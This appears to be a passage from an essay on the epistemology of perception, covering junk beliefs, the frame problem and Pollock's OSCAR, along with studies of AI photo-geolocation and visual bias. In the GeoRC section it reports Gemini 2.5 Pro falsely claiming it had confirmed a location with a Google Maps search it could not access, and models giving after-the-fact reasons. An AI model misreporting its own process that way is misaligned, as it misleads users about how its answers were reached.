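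The proposal suits perception particularly well. When the woman sees Django, she comes to believe there is a dog in the street without first asking whether there is one and then deciding to believe it. She would break a rule against junk beliefs many times a minute, whereas a rule about questions applies to what she can control, such as where she looks next. The rule also covers considering a question, so she can't justify spending an hour on a question about the bumpers by pointing out that it had already occurred to her.

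### A duty to believe

Some philosophers instead emphasise what people fail to believe. In *Resistance to Evidence*, Simion argues that we have epistemic obligations to form beliefs on evidence that is available and undefeated. She regards resistance to easily available evidence as a kind of malfunction. *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts* similarly argues that people who suspend judgement on vaccines or climate change need justification for doing so, just as they would for a belief.

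If the obligation covered all the evidence in a glance, the woman would breach it however hard she worked. Much therefore depends on what counts as "available", and a plausible version has to exclude at least the million combinations. But Simion is right that a lack of interest is sometimes a poor excuse. For example, smoke is still relevant to whether a man's chimney is on fire, even if he would rather not know.

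Another response to Friedman derives reasons for belief from the aim of answering questions. On this approach, evidence gives a person a reason to believe something because believing it would help settle what she is trying to find out. This explains why she has no reason to form beliefs about bumpers. The approach applies less easily to the man and his chimney, because he isn't trying to find out anything.

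### Interests and stakes

Interests may also affect how much evidence a person needs. In 2002 Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath described a traveller in Boston who asks a stranger whether the train makes all the small stops, such as Foxboro, and is told that it does. The traveller seems to know that the train stops at Foxboro if he is on holiday and merely curious, but if his career depends on getting there, he seems not to know and should check, although he has heard the same words. In *Knowledge*, Brian Weatherson defends his own version of the view that knowledge depends on interests.

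This is a different claim from Friedman's. Suppose the woman has seen only the street, so she is about 85% confident that it rained. If it did, she doesn't need to water the plants behind the house, a chore she would pay £1 to avoid. If the plants are parsley worth £3, not watering them would lose her 46p on average, so she can reasonably act as if it rained. If they are rare seedlings worth £200, the average loss is about £31, and she should water them or look for more evidence. Seeing wet roofs would cut that loss to less than £1. On the view that stakes affect knowledge, she may know that it rained if she has parsley but not if she has seedlings. Others would say that she knows the same thing in both cases and only the sensible action differs.

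Now suppose she has no plants, no washing on the line and no curiosity about the weather. The glance still makes rain just as probable, but she has no reason to ask about it.

The two claims even have contrasting implications for junk beliefs. If low stakes reduce the evidence needed for knowledge, junk beliefs should most easily count as knowledge, because nothing depends on them. But on Friedman's principle, nobody should form them at all. Someone could accept both claims by saying that the woman could easily know whether it rained but shouldn't try to find out.

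### The frame problem

Robot designers can't leave this choice to common sense, because a machine has only the common sense that they or its training give it. In 1984 the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the difficulty with three imaginary robots, each of which has to retrieve its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The first finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out. It knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but fails to infer that the bomb will come along, and the bomb explodes. The designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its plans, but the bomb goes off just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They teach a third to separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, and its bomb explodes while it is still outside the room, ignoring thousands of consequences it has found to be irrelevant.

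The third robot failed because it examined each consequence in order to dismiss it. To save time, an agent has to avoid generating most consequences.

Dennett was describing a broad form of what AI researchers call the frame problem. The original, narrower problem was how to tell a program what an action leaves unchanged. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, a designer might have to write up to 100,000 statements such as "moving the wagon does not change the colour of the walls". The natural remedy is to have the program assume that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

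Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in 1987 that this assumption is not enough. Pollock works through their example in *OSCAR*. Jones is alive and a gun is loaded, and someone later fires it at Jones. If the gun has stayed loaded, Jones will die. But by the same assumption Jones should stay alive, which would mean that something went wrong with the shot. The assumption supports both conclusions and gives the program no way to choose between them. Pollock's solution is to follow events in the order they happen. The gun is still loaded when it fires, and this undercuts the reason for expecting Jones to stay alive afterwards.

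Even a program that reasons correctly about Jones must not apply the assumption too freely. If a wall is white now, it will probably be white in one second, in two seconds and at each of infinitely many moments after that. A program that drew all these conclusions would never do anything else.

### Reasoning in two directions

OSCAR, Pollock's reasoning program, avoids this by reasoning forwards from what it perceives and backwards from queries, which are questions that mostly arise from its plans. Pollock sorts its rules by direction. If OSCAR believes "P and Q", it automatically infers P and Q separately. If it believes P and Q separately, it infers "P and Q" only when it has a use for it, because a program that did this automatically would conjoin all its beliefs, then conjoin the results, and never stop. OSCAR also uses the assumption that things stay the same only when reasoning backwards.

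In one of Pollock's test problems, something called Fred looks red at time 1 and blue at time 30. The query is what colour Fred will be at time 50. The table lists every conclusion OSCAR draws about Fred's colour and its strength on Pollock's scale from 0 to 1.

| What prompts the step | Conclusion | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fred looks red at time 1 | Fred is red at 1 | 0.98 |
| The query about time 50 | Fred is red at 50 | 0.904 |
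| Fred looks blue at time 30 | Fred is blue at 30 | 0.98 |
| The query about time 50 | Fred is blue at 50 | 0.960 |
| A search for reasons against "red at 50" | Fred is not red at 50 | 0.960 |

OSCAR draws its conclusions about times 1 and 30 by reasoning forwards from the percepts, and it reaches the others only because of the query. Its confidence that Fred has kept a colour falls as time passes, so the older sighting supports "red at 50" less strongly than the newer one supports "blue at 50". When OSCAR first answers "red", it also starts looking for reasons to think Fred will not be red. The blue percept supplies one, so OSCAR withdraws "red" and answers "blue".

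OSCAR never concludes that Fred was red at time 2 or time 3, or that Fred will be blue at time 51. It doesn't infer that Fred was not green at time 1, though its rule about incompatible colours would let it. It also doesn't form the belief that Fred was red at time 1 *and* blue at time 30. It could draw any of these conclusions in a few steps if a query called for them. They resemble Harman's implicit beliefs. OSCAR's purposes determine the queries and the evidence determines the answers, which is much like the division of labour that Balcerak Jackson and colleagues recommend.

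Designers can't write out all the queries beforehand, because some arise only during planning. In another of Pollock's examples, an agent planning to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich discovers that it doesn't know where the peanut butter is. The agent may also have to look again to answer a query, since it can't work out the time by thinking if it hasn't seen a clock. Because new queries can arise later, a detail from a single glance that is unimportant at seven may matter by noon. If the police ask the woman whether a parked car had its lights on, she can consult only her memory, whereas a robot that had saved the image could check it.

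### What an unasked question can hide

An agent that draws only the conclusions it needs may miss a reason against one of them. Pollock found this problem in OSCAR. In one test, OSCAR knows that red light was shining at time 0, and that something that looks red under such light has at most an 80% chance of being red. At time 1 Fred looks red. To see that it should distrust this appearance, OSCAR needs to conclude that the light is still red at time 1. It could infer this from the assumption that things stay the same, but it uses that assumption only to answer a question. As Pollock first wrote the rule, OSCAR would not have asked whether the light was still red, so it would have gone on believing that Fred was red despite having all the information it needed to see the problem.

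Pollock's remedy was to add what he calls a clue. The clue prompts OSCAR to check whether a condition that makes its percepts unreliable still holds, if it has information that the condition held earlier. With the clue, OSCAR first concludes that Fred is red, then checks whether the light is still red, infers that it is, and withdraws the conclusion about Fred.

The woman could make the same mistake. Suppose she heard on the radio at half past six that it was three degrees below zero. At seven she looks out, wondering only whether her seedlings need water. The road is dark and shiny, so she concludes that the street is wet and that it rained. At that temperature the shine may well be ice. She knows enough to work this out, but her question about the seedlings doesn't lead her to consider it.

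Pollock calls a conclusion *justified* for an agent if it survives all the arguments the agent has constructed so far, and *warranted* if it would survive every argument the agent could construct from the same information. The woman's belief that the street is wet is justified but may not be warranted, and she could lose her justification just by thinking a little longer. Pollock shows that an agent able to use ordinary logic can never finish constructing arguments, so it always has to act on conclusions that further thought might overturn.

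An agent that chooses its own questions can also avoid the ones it doesn't like. Pollock mentions scholars who notice a possible problem for a cherished theory and turn their attention elsewhere. He would not want artificial agents to do this routinely, but he doubts that a simple ban would work, because someone being stalked by a tiger is right to stop thinking about problems for her theory.

So the agent should make some checks regardless of what it cares about. Before it relies on a conclusion, it should check whether anything it already knows gives it reason to think its senses are unreliable in the current conditions, as OSCAR does with the clue. It should also look for conflicts with its other beliefs, as OSCAR does when it looks for reasons to think that Fred will not be red. It needn't search for every conceivable defeater, because that would bring back the second robot's problem.

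Some dangers, such as smoke, a child in the road, or ice, also deserve attention when no current question concerns them. A designer can build in rules that run forwards from every percept to check for these dangers, which takes a little time on each occasion. A check is worthwhile if it takes less time than it saves on average. Suppose that on cold mornings a shiny road is icy one time in 50, that someone who doesn't expect ice has a one in ten chance of falling on it, and that a fall causes her ten hours of trouble on average. Not checking then causes her an average of 72 seconds of trouble a morning, while looking at the thermometer takes about five seconds.

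## Judging what an artificial system infers from one image

Researchers can show an artificial system a photograph, change one detail, show it again, and count how often the system is right. Nobody can do this with the woman at the window, because she can't have the same glance twice.

Working out where a photograph was taken is a good test of what a system can infer from one image, because the answer goes far beyond what the picture shows but is easy to check. Picking out one square kilometre of the Earth's land takes only about 27 bits, and most photographs can hold that much information. The system still has to find the few details that bear on the location and know what they indicate. People do the same task in the online game GeoGuessr, where they guess the location of a scene from Google Street View.

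### The trials of o3

In April 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave a photograph of a beach to o3, a model that OpenAI had released about two weeks earlier. The model correctly identified it as Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Its explanation mentioned tan sand, medium surf and a grey sky, which fit many beaches. Some people suspected that o3 had read location data hidden in the file, traced Piper's internet address or remembered earlier conversations with her.

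The blogger Scott Alexander tried to exclude such explanations in a trial he describes in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, on Astral Codex Ten. He used one Street View scene and several old photographs of his own that had never been online. He copied each picture from his screen into a drawing program and saved it again, which removed any hidden data, and flipped the pictures left to right to make them harder to match. Only one picture came from within a thousand miles of where he was.

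o3 recognised a bare plain on the border of Texas and New Mexico as part of the Llano Estacado, though its exact guess was about 110 miles off. Given some rocks and the flag of an imaginary country, it correctly answered that the picture came from near Gorak Shep in Nepal, to within 8 km. It did worse on other pictures. It took a student's room in California for one in Ohio, and a close-up of a Michigan lawn for the Pacific Northwest. It thought that a brown stretch of the Mekong was the Ganges and ranked the Mekong only fourth, partly because dams have recently made that river less brown. When Alexander added that the photograph dated from 2008, o3 moved the Mekong to first place, but chose a stretch more than a thousand miles from the right one.

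It is hard to say how much o3 inferred from the rocks themselves. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* pointed out that anyone who plants a flag in those mountains and photographs it is probably near Everest. Another reader tested o3 on ten pictures and found that it did best at tourist spots. It placed a scene from Illinois in Japan, 10,500 km away.

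A third reader reported that o3 had mistaken mountains in Kyrgyzstan for mountains in Colorado, and suggested that its training data might include 100 times as many pictures of Colorado's mountains as of Kyrgyzstan's. If o3 started with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of Colorado, it would choose Kyrgyzstan only if the scene was more than 100 times as probable there. Those starting odds are sensible for a picture drawn at random from the internet, but not for one that a traveller has just taken.

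*o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Willison, 2025) describes a five-round match between o3 and Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player ranked just below the top division. o3 won narrowly, although its guess was better in only two rounds. Patterson also gave o3 files with false coordinates. When a scene in the Andes came with coordinates in Bangkok, o3 detected the mismatch and disregarded the coordinates.

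Piper had written a very long prompt for o3, which she believed greatly improved its guesses. A year later, Goedecke tested this on 200 photographs in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*. o3's median error was 83 km when he simply asked where each picture was, and 102 km when he used Piper's prompt. People had credited the prompt with an ability that o3 already had. Two newer models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, did worse than o3, with median errors of 163 and 157 km.

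### Right answers and good reasons

*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) tested models' reasons as well as their answers. Three expert GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion Radu Casapu, wrote 800 lists of reasons for locating 500 scenes. A typical reason links a detail to the places where it occurs. For example, short roadside posts with a vertical reflector and a black cap suggest Austria or the former Yugoslavia.

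A language model then compared each system's list with an expert's. It gave each of the system's reasons a mark from 0 to 100 for how well it matched anything on the expert's list. The average of these marks is called precision. It also marked each of the expert's reasons against the system's list, and the average of those marks is called recall. The final score combines the two:

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

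Suppose a system gives four reasons, scored 100, 50, 0 and 0, and the expert's five reasons are scored 100, 50, 0, 0 and 0. Precision is 37.5, recall is 30 and the overall score is 33. Adding irrelevant reasons lowers precision, and overlooking what the expert noticed lowers recall.

| Source of the reasons | Named the right country | Agreement with an expert's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 90–97% | 57 |
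| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 43 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90% | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69% | 29 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 58% | 24 |
| Reasons invented without the image | – | 18 |

For the last row, a language model received the name of the place but no picture, and made up a plausible list. It scored 18, which is how much agreement a system can get just by listing what is typical of a country. Llama, which saw the picture, scored only slightly higher.

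The experts' agreement with each other was only 57 because none of them listed everything. A low score therefore does not prove that the reasons were bad, since someone might reach the right country from details the expert left out. The language model's marks also differed from those of human graders by about 12 points on a typical list, but they were not consistently higher or lower.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received almost the same scores for their reasons, but Gemini named the right country much more often. This may be because human graders gave credit for citing the same detail as the expert, even if the system drew a different conclusion from it. If the expert cited white lines at the edge of the road as a sign of Africa and the system cited them as a sign of the Middle East, graders still counted the two as agreeing. GPT-4.1 may identify as many relevant details as Gemini does but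 be less accurate about what they indicate.

Talreja and colleagues think that models often guess a place first and then look for reasons to support it. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed one scene in Ukraine and said a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact spot, although it had no access to Google Maps. Gemma 3, a smaller model, placed another scene in North Dakota and cited the power lines as typical of rural North America. Given a lower-resolution copy of the same picture, it answered Kharkiv in Ukraine and again cited the power lines.

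Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Where on Earth?*, scored reasons by their usefulness. They collected 310 pictures that people had located on video, and 861 clues that volunteers confirmed were visible. A system earns credit for each clue it uses, weighted by how much the clue helps. Suppose the language on a sign would allow an answer of quality 0.6 by itself, the road markings 0.5, and the two together 0.7. The language adds 0.6 if we consider it first and 0.2 if second, so its weight is the average, 0.4. The same calculation gives the markings a weight of 0.3. This method avoids giving full credit twice for clues that reveal much the same thing.

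In one study, models scored up to 42.7% higher on pictures from YouTube, which were mostly Western, than on pictures from the Chinese site Bilibili. Even a high average score can therefore be a poor guide to how well a system will do on pictures from a particular region.

### Recognising the place or the photographer

A system can also succeed for a reason nobody thought to check. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where or Who?*, examined five standard collections of test photographs. In four of them, 56% to 98% of the pictures came from photographers whose work was also among the pictures that specialised systems train on or search. One person's photographs tend to share a camera, certain habits and a region, so a system might locate a picture by recognising who took it.

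Jiang and colleagues gave several specialised systems new reference data that contained no pictures by the photographers who took the test images. Since a smaller collection might itself lower accuracy, they also made a control set of the same size by removing pictures at random. A system called PLONK named the right country for 73% of a large collection of street scenes with the control set, but for 47% with the data that excluded the test photographers. Among the systems they tested with the control set, removing pictures at random changed accuracy by little more than one percentage point.

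The table gives results for 5,000 of these scenes. The two general-purpose models, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol, do not use the reference data, so changing it did not affect them.

| System | Right country, usual reference data | Right country, no shared photographers |
|---|---|---|
| PLONK | 74% | 47% |
| GeoRanker | 71% | 48% |
| Copying the location of the most similar picture | 71% | 42% |
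| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 66% | 66% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 58% | 58% |

The general-purpose models moved from fourth and sixth place among 11 systems to first and second. They also came first and second on a set of Flickr photographs, where Gemini located 24% of the images to within 1 km and GPT-6.1-Sol located 17%. Their training data may have included some of these public photographs, and the experiment could not detect whether it did.

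Removing a photographer's pictures might also remove the only pictures of a region. Jiang and colleagues therefore looked at test scenes from areas that the new data still covered, and PLONK's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points even there. The system that copies the location of the most similar picture chose one by the same photographer 58% of the time, compared with the 32% expected if it chose among equally distant pictures regardless of who took them.

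PLONK's original score was weak evidence that it recognised places, because a system that recognised photographers could have done just as well. Separating the photographers made the two explanations predict different results. Similarly, o3's successes could not show that Piper's instructions worked without a comparison to a plain request, which Goedecke later made.

Recognising the photographer can be good evidence of where a picture was taken, for example if she took all her other pictures in Portugal. Human players do something similar, and some of the experts' reasons in GeoRC concerned the Street View car or the quality of its camera. But when PLONK has not seen a photographer's other pictures, we should expect a result closer to 47% than 73%.

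### Answering from expectation

A model can also give the right answer without using much detail from the picture if the object shown is normal. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones they averaged 17%, and 76% of their answers would have been correct for the normal object. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

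The test included optical illusions such as the Müller-Lyer lines. When Vo and colleagues changed the illusions so that the usual answer was wrong, the models were right only 24% of the time. The models seem to have recognised the famous figures and given the usual answer.

More recent models do better, though the two tests used different pictures. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and took the majority answer of 25 people for each picture.

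| | Ordinary pictures correct | Altered pictures correct | Altered pictures given the usual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% | 39.1% |
| Majority of 25 people | 98.9% | 97.5% | at most 2.5% |

Alzahrani and colleagues got these results with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Switching it on in four of the models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only about four percentage points. Telling the models that some pictures were altered and that they should count only what they saw had a similar effect. The models were especially likely to give the usual number when the alteration had removed something, such as a leg.

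An average model gives the usual number for 91.6% of ordinary pictures and 39.1% of altered ones, so the answer "two ears" has a likelihood ratio of 2.3 in favour of an ordinary rabbit. For the majority of 25 people, the ratio is at least 39. A model's report of an unusual number is more informative than its report of the usual one. The average model reports an unusual number for 60.9% of altered pictures and 8.4% of ordinary ones, a ratio of 7.3 in favour of an altered rabbit.

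Expecting the usual number is reasonable outside such tests. If one rabbit picture in 1,000 shows the wrong number of ears, then even when a model reports an unusual number, the chance that the picture really shows one is only about 0.7%. But a factory inspector looking for the one chair with a missing leg gains little from a system that reports four legs because chairs usually have four.

Researchers dispute whether people's expectations change how things look to them or only how they answer, but they can examine a model's internal processing directly. Vo and colleagues recovered the number of legs with 95% accuracy from the output of the models' vision encoders, the parts that first process the image. The models therefore seem to lose the information later, similar to how Payne's hurried students saw a tool well enough but pressed the key for "gun".

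A model locating a photo can make the same mistake if it sees a famous landmark and ignores everything else. *HoloGeo* (2026) proposes a way to reduce this "landmark bias". o3 avoided the mistake in at least one case, when a reader of Astral Codex Ten showed it a picture of Tianducheng, a Chinese development built to look like Paris, and it named the right place.

### What the theories of justification imply

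Most theories of perceptual justification are about people, so applying them to artificial systems involves some guesswork. Concluding from roadside posts that a picture was taken in Austria depends on knowing which countries have such posts, so the justification is inferential for people and machines alike. The theories differ more on whether a machine can have immediate justification for believing there is a post in the picture.

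Reliabilists have the least difficulty, since simple reliabilism doesn't require the system to have experiences. But they have to decide which process to assess. PLONK is fairly reliable on photos by photographers whose work is in its data and much less reliable on photos by others. Burge might also ask whether its correct answers come from a competence at recognising places or only from how someone assembled the reference data.

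Other philosophers care about the reasons for which someone believes something. The juror described earlier had excellent evidence of guilt but trusted it only because of her tea leaves. When Gemini answered "Ukraine", the picture may have contained good evidence for that answer, which would give it something like propositional justification. But if Gemini actually relied on a search that never happened, its belief would not be doxastically justified. It is hard to find out what Gemini relied on, because its stated reasons may be an afterthought, as Gemma's seem to have been when it cited the power lines as evidence for two different continents.

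An answer can be well grounded even if the explanation for it is poor. The champion player Trevor Rainbolt has worked out where pictures of almost nothing but blue sky were taken, and said of one of them that he could never explain how he did it. People who sort chicks by sex usually cannot explain how they do it either. How a system's answer changes when someone alters the picture is therefore better evidence of its reasons than the explanation it gives.

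If a model has no experiences and nothing seems true to it, then on Pryor's and Huemer's views it has no immediate justification for believing that there is a post, however reliable it is. It might still have justification of another kind. Scores on photo-location tests can't show whether a model has experiences, because a system without experiences could give the same answers as one that has them.

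Pollock's version is easier to apply, since he wrote his rules for an artificial agent. One might count the output of a model's vision encoder as its percept. In the leg-counting tests, this percept could support "five legs" while the model answered "four". The model would then resemble Smithies's viewer of the speckled hen, who has justification for believing that the hen has 48 speckles but cannot use it.

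For an explanationist, the model can treat a place as a hypothesis that explains the details in the picture, using only those details. But one photograph cannot show that the camera produces accurate pictures, so support for that assumption must come from the model's training or from someone who has tested the camera.

It is also unclear whether a model's answers express beliefs. Helton's test for a belief is whether strong evidence can change it. By that test, o3's answer about the river looks fairly like a belief, because it changed when Alexander supplied the date. The answers about legs look less like beliefs, because Vo and colleagues found that asking models to check their answers hardly helped and that showing them examples of five-legged pumas did not help at all.

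### Is reading a photograph perceiving?

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, defend an enactive approach, on which none of these tests measures perception in the full sense. On this view, an agent perceives by moving and learning how its movements change what it senses. For example, when a person moves her eyes to the left, what she sees shifts to the right. A system that receives a finished photograph cannot learn this way. In another of their examples, a system that has watched many videos of traffic lights can predict the usual sequence of colours, but has no other knowledge to use when a light breaks.

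Some models explore a photograph to a limited extent. Willison watched o3 spend more than six minutes cropping and enlarging parts of a picture, including a car's number plate, and comparing what it found. This resembles looking more closely at part of a scene. But o3 could find only what the camera had recorded, so it couldn't look at the car from another angle.

Sometimes a system needs to move through a scene to work out where it is. When Alexander gave o3 a picture of his old house in Michigan, it guessed a street in Richfield, Minnesota. He looked up the street and found it uncannily like his old neighbourhood. Perhaps no amount of studying the picture would have told the two apart, but someone standing outside the house could have walked to the corner and read the sign. Two newer tests, *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026) and *GeoAgent* (2026), evaluate systems that can move through a scene.

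The enactive view gives a good reason to distinguish reading a photograph from seeing a place, but it doesn't show that conclusions drawn from a photograph are unjustified. People justifiably learn from pictures about places they have never visited. Rafiee and Sutton could answer that people can do this only because they first learned to perceive by moving around. Even if so, how strongly a picture supports "this is Nepal" depends on its details and on what the system knows about them, whatever we call the process.

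### An evaluator's checklist

Someone deciding how far to trust a system's conclusions from single photographs can make four checks.

1. **Remove other sources of information.** The evaluator should save the picture again from the screen so that no location data survives, switch off web search and the system's memory of earlier conversations, and use photographs that nobody has published. Flipping the picture, as Alexander did, makes it harder to match, but it also reverses any writing and puts traffic on the wrong side of the road. It can therefore remove good evidence too.

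2. **Separate the test pictures from the training pictures.** They should have different photographers as well as different locations. If this means removing training pictures, the evaluator should also try removing the same number at random. If the system's makers keep its training data secret, the safest course is to take new photographs.

3. **Alter the clue that the system cites.** If it says that the roadside posts indicate Austria, the evaluator can erase them or replace them with posts from another country. She should also change something irrelevant, such as a cloud, for comparison. If changing the posts affects the answer no more than changing the cloud does, the system may not have relied on them. Other clues may also have been enough without the posts, so it helps to alter several clues together as well as one at a time.

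4. **Compare stated confidence with accuracy.** Of 100 independent answers that a system gives with 70% confidence, about 70 should be right, typically give or take five. If only 50 are right, the system is overconfident. With ten answers, five correct ones would prove little. o3 was about 70% confident that Alexander's house was in the Minneapolis area, and a well-calibrated system would make such mistakes three times in ten. Its claim to have located the rocks in Nepal to within 8 km was correct, but a system that made such claims regularly would need a better record than o3 had in Goedecke's test, where only 58 of its 200 guesses were within even 25 km.
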